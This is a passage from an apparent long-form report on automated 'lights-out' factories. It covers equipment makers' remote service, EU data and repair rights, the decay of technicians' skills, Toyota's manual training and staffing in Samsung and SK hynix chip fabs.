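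Remote service may lead plants to train fewer technicians, but plants also buy it because skilled workers are scarce. Trumpf's Marcella Montelatici says in *EuroBLECH* (Schilling) that most customers find it hard to recruit and keep skilled operators. Without a specialist in Neukirch, such a plant may have nobody who can repair its machine. But the same contract can give a plant that still has good technicians a reason not to replace them when they retire.

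Mike Hosch, a vice president at the conveyor maker Dorner, told Camillo that predictive maintenance requires better-trained maintenance staff. He recommends training more than one employee so that someone with the right skills is always available when a conveyor stops.

### The makers' case for central repair

Makers argue that remote service is quicker because nobody has to travel before diagnosis begins. In Control Design's *Hands Across the Water*, a Trumpf representative says remote service cuts travel costs and waiting times for customers and lets the company "serve more customers in less time". Some of Trumpf's laser marking machines have more than 240 sensors, so a specialist can check laser power or water temperature from another country. Panel Builder & Systems Integrator's *Consider The OEM Your Machine Tool Service and Support Specialist* makes a similar case for the Japanese company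 Mazak, which trains the technicians who service its machines.

Early warning can help large customers with their own skilled staff. Wiley Industry News reports that Trumpf monitors lasers for Mercedes-Benz, and that more than 80% of service cases can be predicted. Mercedes-Benz can then service a laser before it fails. This figure and the claims about faster repairs come from companies that sell the service.

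The safety argument is stronger. Powerful lasers can blind people, and robot arms can crush them. Hagen Zimer, head of Trumpf's laser business, told bbr that lasers whose light travels through fibre-optic cables need several safety circuits. If a technician bypassed one to restart production, the machine might run normally until it injured someone. This is a good reason for restricting access to safety functions, but not for hiding what an ordinary fault code means.

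### When the connection fails

Midea's factory in Shunde, southern China, makes kitchen appliances and water heaters. *Full 5G Connection at the Shunde Factory*, a case study from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that the factory had more than 1,000 machines, many of them imported. Its powder impregnation lines needed foreign experts on site for repairs. When the Covid pandemic made it difficult for the equipment makers to send them, repairs took longer and cost more, and production suffered.

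Midea connected the lines to a 5G network so that software could monitor them and predict failures. It also introduced augmented reality with live translation, which lets an expert abroad see what a worker sees and guide the repair. GSMA gives no repair times from before or after the change, and the companies that supplied the network were partners in the project. The workers may have learned from the repairs they carried out, but the factory still relied on foreign experts.

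Midea's own IT staff could not maintain the factory's 500 or so industrial computers, so the company had to pay the supplier to do it. Midea moved most of the computers' work to central servers and left only simple terminals on the factory floor, which gave it fewer complicated machines to repair.

A plant can lose an equipment maker's visits and remote help at the same time. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many foreign equipment makers, including DMG MORI and Siemens, stopped supplying Russia or left the country. European sanctions also banned technical assistance, both on site and remote, for many kinds of industrial equipment. A factory cut off in this way can keep its machines running only while it has people who understand them and can find or make the parts. Even those people may be unable to restart a machine that needs a code from its maker.

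Remote access also gives attackers a way in. In December 2015, hackers used stolen passwords to enter the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours, largely because they could send crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. An unattended factory without technicians nearby could not recover this way.

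The danger of a break-in depends on what the connection allows. Someone who broke into Fanuc's ZDT data centre could learn a lot about a customer's production, but could not move a robot if the link only sends data out. Trumpf's specialists need a link that carries commands so that they can restart a machine remotely. That link makes the night shift more productive, but it needs stronger protection because an intruder could also use it to send commands.

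### What rights machine owners have

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives owners and renters of connected products, including industrial machinery, a right to the data their machines generate. They can also share it with a company of their choice, such as an independent repair firm. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a user who cannot get the data directly can request it from the company that holds it, which must provide readily available data free of charge, without undue delay and, where possible, continuously. The law has applied since 12 September 2025.

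The right covers sensor readings, records of malfunctions and information such as the time of each reading, but not conclusions that a maker draws from the data with complex proprietary software. The owner of a Fanuc robot with a worn gearbox can therefore ask for the temperature and motor readings, but not for Fanuc's prediction that the gearbox will soon fail. The right is also limited to data that the maker designed the product to make retrievable.

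An independent repair firm could ask many plants for their data and build its own collection of faults, which might reduce the advantage makers get from pooling. But the firm would need enough customers with the same machines, and records of which repairs worked. The Data Act does not require makers to supply spare parts, repair manuals or unlocking codes.

Makers can also object that the data would reveal trade secrets. According to the Council of the EU, they can withhold or suspend access if the user does not keep the secrets confidential, but can refuse it outright only in exceptional circumstances. The law, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires a maker that refuses to give its reasons in writing and notify the authorities. The user can challenge the decision in court, but this is little help when a production line has stopped.

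This part of the law may change. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 that would let companies refuse to share data if there is a high risk that it would reach firms in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection for trade secrets. A Chinese-owned factory in Germany might then find it harder to get data from its own machines. A draft opinion from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) opposes broad precautionary refusals and would keep refusal as a last resort. In June 2026, European industry groups did not expect Parliament to adopt a position before early 2027.

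Right-to-repair laws go further than the Data Act on parts and manuals, but most of them protect consumers, and a company that buys a robot for its factory is not a consumer. For example, an EU directive that member states had to apply from July 2026 requires makers of products such as washing machines and phones to repair them at a consumer's request. Such rules can extend to working machinery. A law Colorado passed in 2023 requires makers of farm equipment to provide parts, software and manuals to owners and independent repairers, though it does not cover factory robots.

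American copyright law generally prohibits people from breaking software locks, even on machines they own, unless the government grants an exemption. In October 2024 the government allowed owners to break locks to repair commercial food-preparation equipment in places such as restaurants, but rejected a wider request that would have covered industrial equipment.

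## What happens to skill that is seldom used

When machines clear most of their own faults and an equipment maker handles many of the rest remotely, a plant's technicians may go months between difficult repairs. The usual starting point for thinking about this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge wrote about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from aircraft, but much of the argument also applies to factories that run unattended.

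### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate work partly because they think people are unreliable and inefficient. They can automate only what they know how to, so people keep the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection. In a control room, the operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Automation removes the daily practice that taught operators how to take over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions. One who is out of practice may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or the correction. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often.

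When an operator has to step in, something has probably gone wrong that the automatic system could not handle, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most spending on training.

Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

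| Step | Bainbridge's support | Evidence from factories |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the tasks that designers cannot automate | Reasoning | Strong: people still do nearly all repairs, even in highly automated plants |
| Skill fades without practice | Studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators; the fading itself is asserted | Mostly the testimony of veteran workers |
| People cannot watch for rare faults for long | Experiments in which attention failed after about half an hour | Indirect: plants rely on automatic alarms |
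| Useful knowledge comes only from practice with feedback | Reasoning | Some: Toyota needs veterans to interpret machine data |
| People have to step in when conditions are worst | Reasoning | Mixed: many machines can simply stop and wait |
| Later generations will lack the skill of former manual operators | A concern, with no data | Toyota's managers share the concern but have published no measurements |

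Lights-out factories avoid some of the difficulty because a machine tool, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop until a technician arrives. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. The technician then has time to think and to phone the manufacturer, though time alone does not help someone who no longer understands the machine.

### How quickly people lose a skill

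*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. They had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person after that long a gap would do better than only about 8% of freshly trained people.

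Without practice, people lost less skill at physical tasks than at cognitive ones, and less at tasks that depended on speed than at those that depended on accuracy. After a year, a technician might therefore still be able to change a gearbox but be slow to work out that the gearbox was the problem.

It is clearer that unused skill declines than how much it declines. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review with 1,344 results, earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after fairly short gaps.

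Much of the detailed evidence comes from medicine, where people must also perform rare procedures correctly. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that beginners kept an estimated 76% of the speed they had gained and 68% of their reduction in errors. They dropped the needle and thread more often, but did not make more unnecessary holes in the practice tube. Emergency skills can fade sooner. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill declines after four to six months in managing a patient's airway, six to eight months in keyhole surgery, and more than a year in inserting dialysis catheters.

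These studies mostly tested novices, who may forget faster than a technician with 20 years of experience. They also tested known procedures, whereas a technician may have to find an unknown fault. The studies support regular practice, but they do not show exactly how often a robot technician needs it.

New technicians at an automated plant may never have learned the skill, in which case a refresher course can't restore it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical study of how firms should keep people able to take over from AI, calls this failure to learn "never-skilling" and cites research on medical training and software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about people who delegate tasks to AI agents before learning to do the work themselves.

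### What a plant and a country can lose

Even well-practised technicians may not know a particular plant's equipment. Toyota's Kamigo engine plant in Japan monitors about 300 pieces of equipment from a control centre set up in 2022. Toyota Times' *How Automation, Digitalization & Diversity Drive the Kamigo Plant's Evolution* (2025) describes a graph showing a sudden rise in the power needed to machine each part. Workers checked the machine and found a loose nut before it could spoil many parts. Younger employees lead the work on the graphs, but Norio Ito, a senior expert at the plant, said nobody can find the true cause of a problem without fundamental knowledge of the equipment.

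A plant can lose skills when its veterans retire, or never acquire them if it buys a finished production line. Mitsuru Kawai started in Toyota's forging shop and has worked at the company for more than 60 years. In Toyota Times' *Oyaji Kawai Talks Creative Ideas* (2025), he warns that complicated automation with "sensors all over the place" becomes a black box that the staff cannot fix. He says they could spend three months training with the manufacturer, but the manufacturer would bring out a new product a year later.

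A country can lose its supply of trained people even while individual plants keep theirs. In 2008, while expanding engine production abroad, Toyota first tried to use robots to reduce staffing on a Kamigo piston line. Its overseas plants lacked skilled maintenance staff, so the company went back to manual assembly, which it could transfer to them. The case shows that a shortage of people who can repair robots may keep a company from using them. It does not show that those countries lost technicians, since they may never have had enough.

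Individual employers have limited reason to fix such a shortage. *Managing the Human Fallback* sets out the standard economic argument that workers pay for general training themselves, through lower wages while they learn, because they can take those skills to another employer. Firms share the cost only of training in skills specific to the firm. A plant may therefore teach people about its own line but leave basic electrical and mechanical training to someone else. In China's factory belt, the places that offer such training are small.

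A shortage of new technicians can go unnoticed for years because those already trained keep working. Suppose a country has 100,000 technicians, evenly spread over 40-year careers. It needs 2,500 new ones a year to replace those who retire. If it trains only 1,500, the total falls by just 1% in the first year, but after 20 years the country has lost a fifth of its technicians. Toyota anticipated an ageing workforce at its Kamigo plant and in 2013 opened a line there for employees it had rehired after retirement age, according to Toyota Times' *The Kamigo Plant's Efforts to Connect History to the Next Generation* (2025). This keeps experienced people available to teach, but only for a few more years.

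### Toyota's return to manual work

Kawai became worried about manual skills when he saw that Toyota's plants in developing countries still used them, according to Toyota UK Magazine's *TNGA explained*. Younger workers at the Honsha plant in Toyota City had known only automation. Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, asked Kawai to promote craftsmanship across the company's Japanese factories.

The Japan Times' *Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (2014) describes part of Toyota's Honsha facility where people had replaced robots and were hammering red-hot metal into crankshafts. By then Toyota had introduced about 100 workspaces with a lot of manual work over three years, according to a Bloomberg report in the NZ Herald. The company still used robots elsewhere, and at its Motomachi plant 760 of them took part in 96% of the production process.

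Jeffrey Liker, a University of Michigan engineering professor who has written several books about Toyota, visited Honsha in July 2013. Liker describes two of Kawai's methods in Gray's *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes* (2013). Once a week, students drew by hand what happened inside an automated machine and looked for causes of defects. Kawai also stopped some of the automation and had highly skilled workers do the job by hand, which gave them ideas for rebuilding the machine.

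Toyota also shipped an old production line from Brazil to Honsha for training. The line made crankshafts and other parts for low-volume engines, using simple machines and a lot of manual work. In Gray's *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota*, Liker explains that Kawai wanted technicians and engineers to understand forging in detail so that they could improve the robots that did almost all of it.

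Reportedly, defects fell from 2,004 a year to almost none after a year of the drawing exercise, and manual trials helped to halve the complexity of the production lines. According to the Bloomberg report, Toyota cut material waste from crankshafts by about 10% and made the production line 96% shorter than three years earlier, which would turn a 100-metre line into one of four metres.

These claims come from Toyota or from a sympathetic visitor, and none includes a comparison with a similar line that had no manual training. Toyota was also simplifying its machines after the 2008 recession, which could explain much of the improvement. The fall in defects supports studying a machine closely, which workers can do without hammering metal themselves. Some of the numbers are clearly targets. Liker writes that Kawai has had the task of raising productivity by 2% a month for 50 years, which would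 have increased it about 145,000-fold if he had met the target every month.

Kawai (2018), in *Monozukuri Supporting Toyota's Competitiveness*, told investors that Toyota first establishes a process by hand and then automates it with simple, inexpensive machines. One example was a painting robot that copied a craftsman's movements, with less turning at the ends of each stroke. When Kamigo finally automated its piston line in January 2025, reducing the operators from three to none, its engineers had the robots copy details such as the slight tilt with which a person picks up a part.

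Toyota still trains people this way. Toyota Times' *Nurturing People to Take on Challenges* (2024) describes a training line in Honsha's machining division where people still do some of the work by hand. About 300 people had visited it the previous year. Toyota Times' *#3 Toshio Ando, a master of forging* (2021) describes a forging school at the Myochi plant, and Toyota Times' *A Workplace for All* (2025) reports that every division at the Takaoka plant has a room for practising manual skills. But Toyota has not said how many of the 100 workspaces from 2014 remain, or what they cost.

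Most of this training teaches people to make parts and improve lines, but Toyota has separate programmes that are closer to repair. The Japan Institute of Plant Maintenance's *輝2025* reports that Kamigo sends production workers on placements in its maintenance department. Toyota also runs a four-day course, 30 to 50 times a year, on building simple mechanical devices. More than 5,000 people from inside and outside the company have taken it since 2007. Kawai, who also chairs the institute, argues that people who build a device themselves can repair it.

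### Whether the loss matters

Future factories may need different skills, so losing some old ones is not necessarily a problem. Mitsuhiro Morita, who manages the Takaoka plant, says there is "absolutely no need to worry" that machines will eliminate the need for skilled people. His forklift drivers now help to design logistics systems that use robots. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of theories about work and technology, notes that machines do not reduce skill in any simple or inevitable way.

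But even if the total amount of skill stays the same, it may no longer be where a plant needs it. A forklift driver who becomes a logistics designer still works at Takaoka, but when repair skill moves to an equipment maker's service centre, a plant can use it only while its connection and service contract last.

Better machines also need fewer repairs. On the 100-robot line in the earlier maintenance estimate, each of the 4.4 technicians would take part in 20 of the 44 repairs a year. If the robots became ten times as reliable, each technician would take part in only two. If there were ten equally common types of fault, a technician would then work on any one type about once every five years.

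The plant is still better off on average. If failures become ten times rarer, lack of practice would have to make repairs take ten times as long to cancel the gain in availability. If repairs take four times as long, total repair time still falls by 60%. But this holds only if somebody eventually completes every repair. If nobody at a plant can fix a certain fault without the equipment's manufacturer, the plant could have excellent availability for years and then stop for months.

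Records and simulators can replace some practice. Bainbridge thought a very basic simulator could teach operators how a process normally behaves, but that they needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence" when the instructions don't cover a problem.

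Toyota uses digital recordings of its craftspeople to train others, because much of what the craftspeople know is hard to put into words. Remote teaching may work about as well as teaching in person for some procedures. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* found no significant difference in skill loss between students who took refreshers in person and those who took them by video, though the results varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Both groups needed repeated training. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* reports that skills lasted 14 months in some studies but had declined within six months in others.

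### Keeping the ability to restart a plant

A plant can protect itself in several ways, which preserve different things.

| Measure | What it preserves | Experience or likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual drills | Technicians' practice | Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift | People practise only the faults that someone planned |
| Staffed reference line | Practice and knowledge of the process | Toyota has run such lines for more than a decade | It may not resemble the automated line |
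| Escrow of documents and spare parts | The plant's access to codes, programs and parts | Mainly the cost of buying and storing parts | Documents go out of date and nobody practises using them |
| Certified in-house repair | Practice, and proof that it is recent | Health regulators set similar rules for practitioners | Evidence on how often to retest people is inconsistent |

Drills take little time compared with a long stoppage. Two eight-hour drills a year would take up about 0.2% of the plant's time, or less if they coincided with planned servicing. Ten technicians would spend a total of 160 hours a year on them, or 8% of one full-time job. The six-month interval is a guess based on the medical studies, and a plant should shorten it if technicians struggle in the drills.

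A reference line costs more because it needs people every day. If it needs three workers, as Kamigo's piston line did before automation, the plant pays three salaries per shift, minus the value of what the line makes. The expense is easier to justify for parts that customers order in small numbers, since an automated line would spend much of its time on changeovers. The workers also need time on the automated equipment, or they will learn the product but not how to repair the machines.

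Under an escrow agreement, a neutral third party holds manuals, control programs and unlocking codes, and releases them if the maker goes out of business or stops providing support. The maker has to agree to this, so a buyer has the most bargaining power before signing the purchase contract. The plant should keep critical spare parts itself. Stocking them gives up some of the savings that General Motors gets by ordering parts only as they wear out, and some parts, such as batteries, deteriorate in storage.

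To be certified, technicians would need to have done particular repairs within a set period. A four-day course for ten people would take 320 working hours, or 16% of one technician's year, and course fees would be extra. Such training is best done when orders are low. Kamigo expanded its training workshop when the Covid pandemic and the chip shortage cut production.

An annual restart test could check all of these measures. The plant would disconnect the maker's remote link during a planned stop, and its technicians would replace a major part, restore the control program from the stored copy and make a good first piece. The manager would then know how long a restart takes without outside help, and which codes, parts or people are missing.

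## What lights-out plants predict about chip factories

Few plants would lose more from a failed restart than a chip factory, or fab. In May 2026, when unions at Samsung Electronics were preparing an 18-day strike, South Korean prime minister Kim Min-seok warned that one day without chip production could cost up to 1 trillion won ($668 million) in direct losses. Thubron reports in *Samsung avoids worst-case strike scenario as court restricts union action* that Kim put the wider damage at up to 100 trillion won if a stoppage ruined the wafers already in production. Kim had reason to make a strike sound expensive. A late pay deal averted the strike, but the dispute produced unusually good evidence of how many people a fab needs, even though its production floor can look almost empty.

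### Why a modern fab looks unattended

A fab builds chips in layers on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Its machines, called tools, deposit films, print patterns on them, etch away unwanted material, and clean and measure the wafers. Each wafer goes through hundreds of these steps over a few months and returns to the same kinds of tool many times.

Wafers travel in sealed carriers that typically hold up to 25. Vehicles on ceiling rails, known as overhead hoist transport, lower a carrier onto a tool's loading port, and a small robot takes the wafers out one at a time. Nobody has to touch a wafer or expose it to room air. Chipmakers wanted this automation even where labour was cheap, because people shed particles that ruin chips.

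Software makes most of the routine decisions too. Dispatching software chooses each carrier's next tool based on which tools are free, how urgent the order is and how long the wafers can safely wait. The tool then loads a recipe, a stored list of settings such as gas flow, pressure and temperature. If an engineer has already written and tested the recipe, loading it may be all a changeover needs. Operators can follow all this and clear some alarms from an operations room outside the cleanroom.

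Samsung has automated much of its wafer transport and core production, according to ETNews's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026), but people still maintain the tools, supply parts and look after the building's systems. Fabs have therefore automated roughly the same kinds of work as other lights-out factories.

### Who remains

| Staff | What they do | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment engineers and technicians | Service and repair the tools | The fab, or a contractor |
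| Process engineers | Write recipes and find the causes of defects | The fab |
| Facilities staff | Run the gas, water, exhaust and safety systems | The fab, or a contractor |
| Vendor engineers | Install tools and handle difficult faults | The tool maker |

Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, will directly employ about 1,500 people, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung Ramps Up Hiring for $17B Texas Chip Plant, Enters New Phase*. Tool makers such as ASML, Lam Research and KLA are likely to send more than 1,500 engineers during installation. Many of them will leave once the tools work, so the total of 3,000 overstates normal staffing. If all 1,500 Samsung employees worked rotating shifts, about 340 would be on site at any hour. The fab's initial target is 50,000 wafers a month, or about 33 per employee.

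Samsung had to tell a South Korean court how many people its existing fabs would need during a strike. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *법원 “쟁의 중 평상시 수준 인력 유지해야”* reports that the company put the number at about 7,000 of the 78,000 people in its chip division, to protect the equipment, wafers and safety systems. If the 7,000 covered all three daily shifts, about 2,300 would be at work at a time across the division's sites.

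Samsung wanted as many people as possible to stay at work, so its figure may be high. The union argued that the smaller crews used on weekends and holidays would be enough. The court required normal staffing on "weekdays or weekends and holidays", which each side interpreted in its own favour. Song (2026) reports in *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks* that more than 30,000 workers were expected to walk out.

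The court's list of work that had to continue shows what these people do. According to the Dong-Ilbo's *법원 “삼전 노조, 웨이퍼 작업 등에 인력·시간 정상 유지해야”* (2026), it includes looking after the chemicals for cleaning masks (the stencils for printing patterns) and the pipes inside the tools, moving stalled wafers, and following up defects. Exhaust, drainage and disaster-prevention systems also need staff.

The judges also accepted that a wafer can spoil if it waits too long for the next step. Its surface may oxidise, chemicals may settle on it, or etching may go too far. A stopped machining cell at Fanuc loses only time, because the castings can sit on a pallet until Monday, but a fab that stops for a weekend could lose months of earlier work.

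### A night with many workers missing

Before the planned strike, many workers at Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex joined a protest and then missed one night shift. Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung*, citing Reuters, reports that memory chip output fell by 18% and output of chips made for other companies (foundry production) fell by 58%.

The estimates come from the union, which wanted to show its strength, and Samsung neither confirmed nor denied them. Other shifts may have made up some of the lost output. Still, this is closer to a test of an unattended fab than any company's announcement, because it measures production when people are absent.

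Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* attributes the gap between the two figures to the greater automation of the memory lines. Product variety probably matters too. A memory fab makes large numbers of a few designs, while a foundry makes many designs for many customers and has more recipes to adjust. That would fit other lights-out plants, which run best on long batches of few products.

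### One maintenance job on an etch tool

An etch tool removes material from a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas, in a vacuum chamber. Some of the residue sticks to the chamber walls and can flake off onto later wafers. The plasma also wears away parts such as the ring around the wafer. Technicians therefore open the chamber periodically to clean it and replace the worn parts.

The times in this table are assumptions for a fairly smooth job. Real times vary with the tool and the process.

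| Step | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Purge and cool | The tool pumps out hazardous gases and the chamber cools | 1 |
| Vent and open | Nitrogen brings the chamber to normal air pressure; technicians lock off power and gas and lift the lid | 0.5 |
| Wet clean | Technicians wipe residue from the walls with liquid cleaners | 2.5 |
| Replace parts | They fit new rings and seals and tighten the bolts | 1 |
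| Pump down | Pumps restore the vacuum and draw moisture off the walls | 2 |
| Leak check | Technicians close the valves to the pumps and watch the pressure | 0.5 |
| Requalify | The tool processes conditioning and test wafers, and engineers check the results | 4.5 |
| Total | | 12 |

The leak rate is the chamber's volume multiplied by the rise in pressure per minute. If the pressure in a 60-litre chamber rises by 5 millitorr in five minutes, the rate is 60 millitorr-litres a minute. (A millitorr is a little over a millionth of normal air pressure.) Damp walls also give off gas, which can look like a leak, but it tails off as the walls dry, while a leak continues at much the same rate. The technician has to decide whether to keep pumping or look for a bad seal, for instance by spraying helium around the joints and checking whether any gets inside.

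Requalification means proving that the tool can make good chips again. Plasma behaves differently against a freshly cleaned wall, so the tool first processes wafers with no product on them to build up a thin coating on the chamber. Instruments then count the particles on test wafers and measure how much material the tool removed at many points on each wafer.

If the edge of the test wafer has lost too much material, the new ring may be slightly off centre, the wafer may be too warm, or a gas valve may be giving a false reading. An engineer who knows the tool can often tell from the pattern of loss which cause to check first. Someone who guesses wrong may reopen a chamber that has nothing wrong with it and add most of another 12 hours to the job.

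Passing a faulty chamber can do more damage. If the chamber processes 20 wafers an hour and nobody notices the fault for eight hours, 160 defective wafers move on to the next step. A technician who replaces a robot's gearbox can see within minutes whether the arm reaches the right position, but some chip defects don't show until an electrical test weeks later.

### How many calls 1,000 tools make

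Suppose a fab has 1,000 tools and each needs human help every 200 hours on average:

calls per day = 1,000 × 24 / 200 = 120

That is one call every 12 minutes, or 120 a day. Suppose 96 of these calls each take one technician half an hour, and the other 24 are jobs like the chamber clean that each take ten hours of labour. The work comes to 288 hours a day, which requires 12 technicians on duty at all times. Covering those 12 positions takes about 53 employees, a small fraction of the 1,500 at Taylor. Either a fab needs most of its staff for other work, or the 200-hour figure is too optimistic.

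The night at Pyeongtaek suggests that 200 hours between calls is too optimistic. If 1,000 tools work in parallel and nobody answers a call for eight hours, the output formula for parallel cells gives a loss of only 2% at that interval. To lose 18%, each tool would have to need help about every 20 hours, which would mean 1,200 calls a day across the fab. To lose 58%, each would have to need help about every four hours. These intervals may be too long, because some of the staff did come to work, or too short, because a shortage of people to start new wafers could have cut output without stopping any tools. The calculation therefore gives only a rough idea of how much a fab depends on people.

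The next table shows how often a fab with 1,000 tools could get through an eight-hour night without any calls. The automatic recovery rates are based on each tool halting every 200 hours.

| Average time between calls per tool | Automatic recovery needed | Calls per night | Chance of a night without calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | None | 40 | Practically zero |
| 2,000 hours | 90% | 4 | 2% |
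| 20,000 hours | 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 156,000 hours | 99.87% | 0.05 | 95% |

A fab can leave some calls unanswered overnight because it usually has several tools for each step. If one of ten etch tools stops, the other nine can process its wafers. If each tool ran 2,000 hours between calls, four would be down by morning and the fab would lose about 0.2% of the night's output. The night crew could then stay at home if every step had a spare tool and the waiting wafers did not spoil. Where only one tool can do a step, the fab still needs a technician nearby.

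A night crew also looks cheap compared with downtime. On Kim's upper estimate, an eight-hour shift's output is worth about $223 million, so losing 2% of it costs about $4.5 million. If 2,300 people are on duty and each costs $500 a shift, the shift's wages are about $1.2 million. Sending all of them home would save money only if each tool could run for about 760 hours between calls. That estimate leaves out spoiled wafers and the people who run the safety systems.

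### Plans for 2030

In February 2026, Samsung announced that it would turn all its manufacturing operations into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 (Zawya, *Samsung Electronics announces strategy to transition global manufacturing into 'AI-Driven Factories'*). The company described AI agents (software that plans and carries out a task in several steps) for production, quality and logistics, along with several kinds of robot. Samsung promised autonomy in the announcement, but not factories without people.

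The bolder goal of unmanned fabs by 2030 comes largely from one Korean newspaper, ETNews. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, Clubic and UDN's *擺脫工會威脅！三星傳2030年前實現無人晶圓廠 邁向全自動化* all trace it there, so they don't independently confirm it. According to ETNews, a new Samsung robotics team plans to choose partners in 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots in fabs from 2028. That would leave about two years to get from the first robots to a fab without people.

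SK hynix, Samsung's South Korean rival in memory chips, wants an "autonomous fab" by 2030. Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, told a conference that demand for AI chips was growing faster than the company could build fabs, so existing ones had to produce more (The Korea Times, 2026). SK hynix therefore has a reason to automate even if it cuts no jobs, because a fab that needs 5% fewer repair hours can make more chips with the same staff.

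| Company | Target or plan | Reported result | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Unmanned fabs by 2030, according to press reports | Production staff down about 85%, breakdowns down nearly 90% | Converted packaging lines only |
| Samsung | Robots in fabs from 2028 | None | |
| SK hynix | Autonomous fab by 2030 | Processing time down more than 50% | Areas such as tool maintenance and defect analysis |
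| SK hynix | About 30% less parts inventory | None | |
| Lam Research | A robot to maintain etch tools | More than twice the accuracy of people | Fitting consumable parts |

Every result in the table is a company's claim about itself. The packaging figures, which Clubic reports, are the most impressive. Packaging comes after the wafer is finished, when machines cut it into chips and enclose them, so it is more like electronics assembly than etching. The 85% refers to production staff, which may exclude the people who repair the machines. Even if fab tools improved as much, from 200 hours between breakdowns to 2,000, a fab with 1,000 tools would still have 12 breakdowns a day.

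### AI systems for fault diagnosis

Samsung used to keep production data, including error codes, inside its fabs for security, so a tool maker had to send someone to look at a fault. Clubic reports that the company has opened a data-sharing platform to more than 60 equipment suppliers so they can diagnose faults remotely, and UDN adds that they can also take some corrective measures this way. Neither gives repair times before and after the change. The platform brings chipmaking the kind of remote service that robot and laser makers already sell, and it may similarly move diagnostic practice from the fab to its suppliers.

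At SK hynix, AI systems draw on engineers' past judgements to help others make decisions. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* quotes Doh as saying that this has more than halved processing times in tool maintenance and defect analysis. He did not give the original times. If diagnosis takes one hour before a 12-hour chamber clean, halving the diagnosis time shortens the job by only 4%. The gain would be much larger for an unfamiliar defect that takes engineers three days to trace and an hour to correct.

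SK hynix is also testing AI agents on the packaging and test lines at its Cheongju site. The company expects to finish the tests by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*. It has not disclosed which equipment they cover. It reportedly judges the employees who approve new equipment partly on whether they validate and deploy the AI software successfully. This gives them a reason to make the project work, but also to approve software that isn't ready.

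Both companies are buying a lot of computing power for these plans. NVIDIA describes a system for Samsung's chipmaking that has more than 50,000 of its processors and will be used for predictive maintenance, among other things. Computing power can help find a fault earlier, but someone still has to open the chamber to fix it.

### Dextro and the physical work

Lam Research, an American maker of etch and deposition tools, launched a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. It is a mobile unit with one arm and interchangeable hands for three tasks, including installing and securing consumable parts and cleaning the chamber, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. Lam claims that Dextro fits consumables more than twice as accurately as people do. Accuracy matters because a consumable ring that sits slightly off centre can spoil the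 edge of every wafer.

Price (2024) explains in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* that a person still controls the robot. Dextro can save a fab from sending a team of technicians into a tool, but the fab still needs a skilled operator. Lam's accuracy figure doesn't show how much sooner the tool returns to production. In the 12-hour example, cleaning and replacing parts take three and a half hours. If a robot did both in half the time, the job would still take more than ten hours. Better fitting could save more time if fewer tools then failed requalification.

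Young Ju Kim, who heads Samsung's memory etch technology team, praised the robot's "error-free maintenance" in Cleanroom Technology's *Lam Research unveils fab maintenance robot for semiconductor production* (2025). The endorsement comes from an important customer in a launch announcement and includes no error rate.

Samsung is likely to make tool maintenance the first job for its own fab robots, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. Contractors and on-site engineers do this work now. An industry source told the newspaper that robots should advance faster in fabs than in less orderly places because the routes, equipment and surroundings are known in advance. But parts sit in different places on different tools and each tool has its own maintenance procedure, so Samsung first has to standardise the work. Exame's *Não é só o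 smartphone* noted in November 2026 that there were still no figures for how long Samsung's robots would take to do a task or how often people would have to step in.

Chipmakers have started on the simpler standards. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly working on a common way to charge mobile robots in fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). A common charger would let a fab mix robots from several makers, much as a common carrier lets it mix tools, but it would not help a robot find the bolts on an unfamiliar chamber.

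### How far Fanuc's precedent applies

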